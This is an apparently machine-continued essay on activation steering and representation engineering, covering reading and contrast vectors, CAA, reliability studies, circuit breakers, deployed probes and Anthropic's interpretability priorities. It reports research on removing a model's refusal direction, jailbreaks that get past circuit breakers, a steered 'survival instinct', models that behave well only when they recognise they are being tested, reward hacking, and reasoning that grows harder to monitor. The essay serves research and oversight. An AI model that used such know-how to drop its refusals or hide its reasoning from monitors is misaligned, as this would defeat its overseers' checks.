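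Zou and colleagues compared the reading vector with their own variant of ActAdd, which takes the difference between the activations at the last token of the two prompts. They say this variant outperformed the original, but they give no figures for the original. The reading vector beat the variant by 3.6 points on the larger model and by only 0.4 on the smaller one.

The large gains came from the contrast vector, which closely resembles ActAdd. Both methods subtract the activations for one prompt from those for another, without PCA. The main difference is that the contrast vector is computed anew for each question and applied at many layers. LoRRA's training also used contrast vectors, and with β = 0 it did not use the reading vector. The table therefore strongly supports steering with contrasting prompts, but only weakly supports the way Zou's group extracts a reading vector.

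Zou and colleagues also gave examples of using the reading vector to control a model's honesty. When they subtracted the vector, a model that had correctly named Mount Everest as the highest mountain claimed that the highest mountain was in the United States.

They then tried LoRRA on a benchmark of text-based games that tracks how often a player behaves immorally or seeks power. In 30 games, training the 13B model away from both lowered its immorality score from 96.6 to 92.4 and its power score from 105.4 to 99.9, without lowering its reward. Training it in the opposite direction barely changed either score. Training the 7B model away from both lowered its immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5, and training it in the opposite direction raised the score to 110.0. These changes are modest, but the model was choosing actions over a whole game, which is closer to what a developer would want to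 control than answering multiple-choice questions.

### Averages instead of single pairs

Two other groups published similar methods in 2023, and their results help explain which vectors steer well. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered individual attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. They trained a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones, chose the few dozen heads whose probes were most accurate, and shifted the output of those heads in a truthful direction for every token the model generated.

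Li and colleagues scored a model by multiplying the share of its answers that were true by the share that were informative, so that it couldn't do well by always replying "I have no comment". Steering raised the score of Alpaca, a LLaMA model trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Stronger steering made the models give more of those empty replies. Unlike Zou's group, Li and colleagues found their directions with questions from TruthfulQA, though they tested on different ones. The same directions raised accuracy on three other question sets by 1.5 to 4.7 points.

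Their most useful comparison was between ways of choosing the direction. LLaMA-7B scored 30.5% unaltered and 31.2% when steered along a random direction. Steering along the probe's direction gave 34.8%, and using the difference between the average activations for true and false answers gave 42.3%. This matches Zou's utility experiment, where logistic regression classified best but hardly steered the model.

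Averaging is also the main idea of contrastive activation addition (CAA), from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Nina Panickssery published as Nina Rimsky at the time, and Turner is a co-author. They take a question with two possible answers, A and B, one of which shows the behaviour they want to control. They run the model on the question followed by "A" and on the same question followed by "B", and subtract the activations at the answer letter. The steering vector is the average difference over hundreds of questions:

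v = (1/n) Σ [h(question, answer with the behaviour) − h(question, answer without it)]

Each pair differs in a single token, and averaging tends to cancel out the quirks of particular questions. They add the vector at every position after the user's prompt, while ActAdd adds its vector only at the start.

They tested seven behaviours on Llama 2 Chat. For "survival instinct", the 13B model assigned an average probability of 0.35 to answers that favour its own preservation. This rose to 0.63 when they added the vector and fell to 0.28 when they subtracted it. Steering usually had a further effect when a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) already asked for the same behaviour, and it also worked on open-ended answers.

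Steering didn't work equally well everywhere. Adding the sycophancy vector to the 13B model slightly lowered its rate of sycophantic multiple-choice answers, from 0.63 to 0.60. On a test of general knowledge, the average probability of a correct answer was 0.63 without steering and ranged from 0.57 to 0.65 with it. Larger coefficients also made the model's writing worse.

### How the two lines of work relate

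Turner's group posted their GPT-2-XL results on a forum in May 2023 and wrote them up as a paper in August. Li and colleagues published in June and cited the forum post, Zou and colleagues followed in October, and CAA appeared in December. Subramani and colleagues had already steered a language model with added vectors in 2022, but they had to search for each vector by optimisation. Researchers had also long edited generated images in a similar way.

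Zou and colleagues describe ActAdd as the culmination of a series of blog posts and say that they build on this line of work. They say their own work differs because they study reading together with control, and tune the model's weights as well as its activations. Turner and colleagues, in their revised paper, write that Li's group developed a similar method independently, and that representation engineering "also followed our work". The difference they mention is that they steered other models on other tasks. Panickssery and colleagues, who include Turner, are more critical of ActAdd, writing that it doesn't work consistently across behaviours and isn't robust to different prompts.

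Both lines of work run a model on contrasting prompts and subtract one set of activations from the other. Zou's group built a wider programme around this step, in which the same direction should both detect a concept and control it, and each use checks the other. Turner's line soon moved the same way. Panickssery and colleagues found that their refusal vector could also detect refusal, since phrases such as "I cannot help" scored high on it.

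The two approaches differ more clearly in weight tuning. Hendrycks, who comments on the forum as Dan H, explained that "representation" in the name covers both weights and activations, and that many of the best-performing methods, such as LoRRA, change the weights. Their goals also differ. Zou's group wanted to monitor and control properties that matter for safety, while Turner's mainly hoped to bring out abilities that prompting misses.

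### Disputes over credit

Hendrycks criticised Turner's forum post soon after it appeared, months before his own paper with Zou. He asked for a more thorough review of earlier research, partly because confusing formatting had led him to think that the review covered only two papers, when it cited 14. He also objected that the post compared activation addition with task arithmetic in only one sentence of a footnote. In task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues published in December 2022, researchers train a model further on some task, subtract its old weights from its new ones, and then add or subtract this difference to strengthen or weaken what the model learned. Hendrycks thought the two methods were similar enough to need a fuller comparison, preferably with experiments.

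Turner replied that the methods were very different. Task arithmetic changes weights and requires extra training, while activation addition changes activations and requires only a few runs of the model. He pointed out that the post claimed only to be the first to steer a language model with added vectors without using optimisation. Another commenter sided with Hendrycks and saw all these methods as variations on one idea, moving a model's activations or weights along a direction. Turner thanked him and expected the criticism to improve the paper.

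Turner was right about the practical difference, which matters to someone who wants to try twenty vectors in an afternoon. But Hendrycks was also right to ask whether the more efficient method performs worse, and that can't be settled by efficiency alone. The revised paper lists task arithmetic beside ActAdd in a table of related methods but includes no experimental comparison with further training. Panickssery and colleagues did compare CAA with further training, though not with task arithmetic. Ordinary training reached over 90% accuracy on most of their multiple-choice tests, and adding CAA on top moved open-ended answers further in both directions for three of the seven behaviours.

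In April 2024 Zou and Hendrycks objected to a forum post by Andy Arditi and colleagues, which reported that a single direction controls whether a chat model refuses harmful requests. The post was an early version of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In messages that Hendrycks posted for him, Zou wrote that a section of the 2023 paper "shows exactly this", and pointed to an online demonstration in which adding a "harmlessness" direction made a model comply with a harmful request. In a later message, which Hendrycks had lightly edited, Zou added that knowingly omitting the most closely related experiments generally counts as plagiarism or citation misconduct, though the norms for a blog post are weaker.

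Arditi apologised for omitting a related work section, added one that cited Zou's paper, and rejected the charge of duplication. He argued that the section Zou had in mind concerned a direction that tracked harmfulness rather than refusal. The direction still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones after a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards) had stopped the model from refusing. Zou's group had then used it to make a model refuse more, whereas Arditi's main result was a reliable way to stop models refusing while keeping their text coherent. He had not known about the demonstration, which covered one prompt on one model.

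Zou answered that getting a model to stop refusing only requires reversing the sign of the direction. This is true of the formula, but Arditi reported that his group had tried it and could not get it to work consistently without damaging the text. Neither side posted a systematic comparison. The case for a citation was much stronger than the case that the work was the same. Neel Nanda, the refusal paper's last author, agreed that Zou's work was highly relevant and said he would cite it. Hendrycks wrote that this settled the matter, provided the coverage was fair. The published paper does cite Zou and colleagues.

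## Independent tests and use by AI developers

Zou's and Turner's groups mostly reported average results on a handful of models. If a steering vector makes a model less sycophantic on 70 questions and more sycophantic on 30, the average may still improve, but a developer couldn't rely on the vector for any particular question.

### How often steering backfires

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested contrastive activation addition (CAA), which averages activation differences over many pairs of answers, on 40 multiple-choice datasets and two chat models. For each individual question, they measured how far the model leaned towards the answer that shows the target behaviour, using the difference between the two answers' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. They repeated this at seven steering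 strengths and fitted a straight line, whose slope they call steerability. The slope is the change in the logit difference for each extra unit of steering, so a negative slope means that the vector pushes the model the wrong way.

Every behaviour had some questions with a negative slope, and in several datasets almost half the questions had one. One trivial cause was that some vectors worked better when the desired answer had the letter A and others when it had the letter B. This happened even though the training data contained both equally often, so balancing the data doesn't solve the problem.

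Vectors that worked on the original prompts mostly kept working when the researchers added instructions for or against the behaviour, though usually less well. They transferred best where the unsteered model already behaved similarly with and without those instructions. This is a drawback because developers want steering mainly for behaviour that a model doesn't already show.

Better training prompts don't seem to make steering vectors reliable either. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of prompt. The vectors trained on each kind had the intended effect on average but often had the opposite effect on single examples, and no kind was clearly best.

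*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) found similar trouble with related methods in tests of up to 36 models from 14 families. One method it tested, the function vector, compresses worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, into a vector that should make the model do the task without seeing the examples. With default settings, only 20% of the combinations of model and task reached 90% of the accuracy that five real examples give. An extensive search for better settings raised that share to 52%. These methods aren't Zou's or Turner's, but the results show that a method's success on a few models is weak evidence that it will work on others.

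### Predicting when a vector will work

Researchers can partly predict these failures from the training activations. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), studied 36 datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat, including one in which the model chooses between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences used to compute a vector pointed in similar directions.

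Suppose two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the similarity is only 0.32, so the average represents both pairs poorly. Braun also found that steering works better when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlap less along the steering vector.

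Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (variance among positive activations + variance among negative activations)

Here v is the steering vector, and each variance is summed over all the entries of the activations. The ratio is high when the two groups are far apart compared with the spread within each. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76, so it accounts for somewhat over half of the variation. In artificial data with a known true direction, the ratio also closely tracked how well the averaged vector recovered that direction. A developer could compute the ratio before steering and drop the unpromising vectors. But Bhattarai and Alhanai tested only CAA on multiple-choice questions, and they acknowledge that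 the correlation doesn't show that separation causes steering to succeed.

A steering vector may change a model's behavior for reasons unrelated to the concept it is meant to represent. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy and compared the vector with random directions, after adjusting each one to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The real vector beat all 320 ordinary random directions. They then built 320 stricter comparisons by randomly flipping the signs of the activation differences used to build the real vector. Four of these beat the real vector, so it failed the threshold they had set in advance. The results show that beating ordinary random directions is an easy test, since in a space of thousands of dimensions nearly all of them are almost at right angles to the vector. The effect may still have been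 related to sycophancy, because all four directions that beat the real vector pointed in nearly the same direction as it did.

### Steering against prompting

Developers can prompt a model to behave differently, so steering has to offer something a prompt doesn't. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford, including Potts, compared prompting and steering on two Gemma 2 models and hundreds of narrow concepts. It has separate tests for detection and steering. In the detection test, a method has to distinguish text that contains a concept from text that doesn't. In the steering test, the model has to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its reply. Another language model gives the reply separate ratings from 0 to 2 for the concept, the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of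 them is zero.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Fine-tuning with small weight corrections | not tested | 0.62 |
| Difference of averages | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Logistic-regression probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Zou's LAT | 0.71 | 0.13 |

Simple directions detected concepts about as well as a prompted model did, but they steered far worse. LAT did poorly at both detection and steering. However, the benchmark gave it ordinary text with and without each concept, rather than the carefully designed task prompts to which Zou credits the method's success, so this was not LAT at its best. Sparse autoencoders, a favourite tool of circuit researchers, did no better overall. They were also at a disadvantage because the benchmark's concepts came from automatic labels for their features, and some of those labels may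 be wrong.

Later training methods have narrowed the gap between steering and prompting. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) introduced a steering method that learns from 800 contrasting pairs and is competitive with prompts engineered by a language model. Earlier supervised steering methods had not consistently beaten such prompts.

Turner's own experience at Google DeepMind was discouraging. In *Steering Gemini with BiDPO* (2025), Turner and Kurzeja described training a steering vector directly, so that adding it makes correct answers more likely and subtracting it makes them less likely. On an early version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vector trained on 256 TruthfulQA questions raised accuracy by 16 percentage points, while putting the same questions in the prompt as examples raised it by only 4. After Google updated Gemini, the vector raised accuracy from 75% to 92.6%, about as large a gain as before, but prompting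 reached 95% and fine-tuning at least matched that. An internal team that had strongly preferred the steered model before the update now strongly preferred the prompted one.

Steering's advantage shrank because the new Gemini was better at learning from its prompt, not because steering had become weaker, and newer models may reduce the advantage further in the same way. Turner and Kurzeja also inspected TruthfulQA by hand and judged its multiple-choice version to be low quality, so the vector may have learned superficial patterns in the answers. This also affects Zou's results, because his main comparison of steering methods used the same test. His controllers had less opportunity to learn such patterns because they didn't train on the test's correct answers, but bad questions would still distort their scores.

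Steering could be more useful where a prompt is no longer enough, for example with a model whose training has made it dishonest. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* reports that a single honesty direction taken from an aligned model still worked after that model was trained further. Steering with it raised the honesty rate from 53.6% to 81.2% when instructions pushed the model to lie, and from 46.2% to 79.4% when harmful training had made the model dishonest. This result is much closer to what Zou hoped for than a higher score on misconception questions.

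### Circuit breakers

Zou's main application of his own ideas changes a model's weights. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), Zou, Phan and colleagues train a model so that its activations for harmful content no longer resemble the original ones. Despite the name, the method doesn't require anyone to find a circuit. They need two sets of text, one harmful and one harmless, and a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. The training minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

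rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h_old, h_new)), on harmful text

retention loss = ‖h_old − h_new‖, on harmless text

Here h_old and h_new are the activations of the original and the retrained model. If a harmful passage originally produced (3, 4) and now produces (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, so the rerouting loss is 0.96. If it now produces (4, −3), the two activations are at right angles and the loss is zero. The retention loss penalises any change in the activations on harmless text. During training, the researchers shift weight from the rerouting loss to the retention loss.

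The researchers hope that a model which starts to write something harmful will lapse into nonsense or stop, whatever the prompt. Ordinary refusal training instead teaches a model to recognise harmful requests, so it can fail when a request is disguised in a new way. In the researchers' own tests, the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over a range of attacks, fell from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% for a Mistral model. The models' general abilities barely changed.

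Zou's company, Gray Swan, ran a public jailbreaking contest in 2024 that included its own models. Human contestants can change tactics when an attack fails, unlike a fixed benchmark, but Gray Swan had a commercial interest in the outcome. In later tests, attackers who adapted their methods to the defence got past circuit breakers far more often than the original results suggested.

Circuit breakers are still good evidence that activations make a useful training target. They provide less evidence about directions, since using them doesn't require identifying a direction for harmfulness.

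### What developers have adopted

Reading activations is more widely used than steering. Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, spent years on circuits and sparse autoencoders. In March 2025 his team reported that ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent in users' messages better than probes built on sparse autoencoder features, especially on unfamiliar data. The team also said it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced a wider change, from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working directly on safety problems. It advises researchers to start with prompting, steering, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, and to design something more complex only if these fail.

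*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), by János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes probes designed to detect people using Gemini for cyberattacks. Existing probes worked well on short inputs but badly on long ones, where a few suspicious tokens may sit among many thousands of harmless ones. Averaging the scores of all the tokens can hide the suspicious ones, so the researchers designed probes that respond to the strongest scores. The probes also needed varied training data. Combining a probe with a separate language model that checks the harder cases gave the best results for the computation used. The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations that Gemini has already computed. Google used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

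This supports Zou's claim that researchers can monitor a model at the level of concepts without knowing its circuits. The Gemini probes, however, learn from labelled examples, as probes did long before 2023, and they look for misuse, which is easier to label than lying. A probe for honesty would still face the confounded training data that critics have found in lie detectors. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, has tried to detect something harder. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how developers score its work instead of doing the task.

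Anthropic has used steering mainly to investigate its models. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model in September 2025, describes an experiment on whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested. Researchers suppressed activation patterns associated with that recognition while the model ran, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Occasional failures of steering matter less in research than in a product, because researchers can rerun the experiment and examine each result.

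Anthropic also reads activations without choosing a concept beforehand. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that a description is true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

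A natural language autoencoder is top-down in Zou's sense because it works with whole activations, regardless of how the network computed them. It also avoids a weakness of his approach, which is that a researcher can learn only about honesty from an honesty direction.

### What circuit research has achieved

Circuit researchers have meanwhile explained behaviour that seemed too hard to explain in 2023. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial model. They replaced parts of the network with sparse features and graphed which features influenced others. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas and combined them with features for capitals to reach Austin. When it wrote rhyming couplets, features for a possible rhyming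 word were active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a line that ended differently.

Planning a rhyme is a high-level behaviour, so these results are evidence against the view that circuits can explain only simple behaviour. Zou could point out that the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse. The method also doesn't explain how the model decides which earlier tokens to attend to.

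Some later work addresses practical failures. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025) examines why Claude 3.5 Haiku gets multiple-choice questions wrong when they have a harmful framing. Accuracy fell from 100% to 48.1%, and the researchers traced a mechanism for the drop and tested it by intervening on a single feature. A probe could have detected the harmful framing but wouldn't have explained how it led to wrong answers.

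Circuits may also help explain why steering is so uneven. A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer behaviour. This suggests that when a direction is easy to read but useless for control, the later layers may be making little use of it. Zou's termination test, which removes a direction to see whether performance drops, can reveal such a case, but explaining it requires studying the connections.

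### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much of this circuit work, announced on 3 December 2026 that it had changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the past year has moved towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team is also studying model cognition "at different levels of abstraction".

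Monitoring models' activations directly has become more urgent because reading what a model writes is becoming a less reliable way to monitor it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of incidents is also growing, including attacks by AI systems on real people's computers, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what drove its decision.

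Anthropic already has tools for intermediate levels, such as its Jacobian lens, which estimates how changes in an activation would affect the model's later output and uses these estimates to read out the concepts present at a given layer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (October 2026) describes an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The lens is a single linear map at each layer, so it resembles Zou's reading vectors much more than a circuit diagram.

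Anthropic has now reorganised its research around a concern much like Zou's 2024 complaint about practical impact, and its interest in several levels of abstraction fits his argument from emergence. But Lindsey's reasons concern what safety work needs soon, and they don't imply that circuits can't in principle explain a network. Finding the root cause of an incident also isn't a purely top-down task. An investigator may begin with a concept that was active when the model misbehaved, but she has to trace causes through the network to establish why it was active and how it changed the model's decision.
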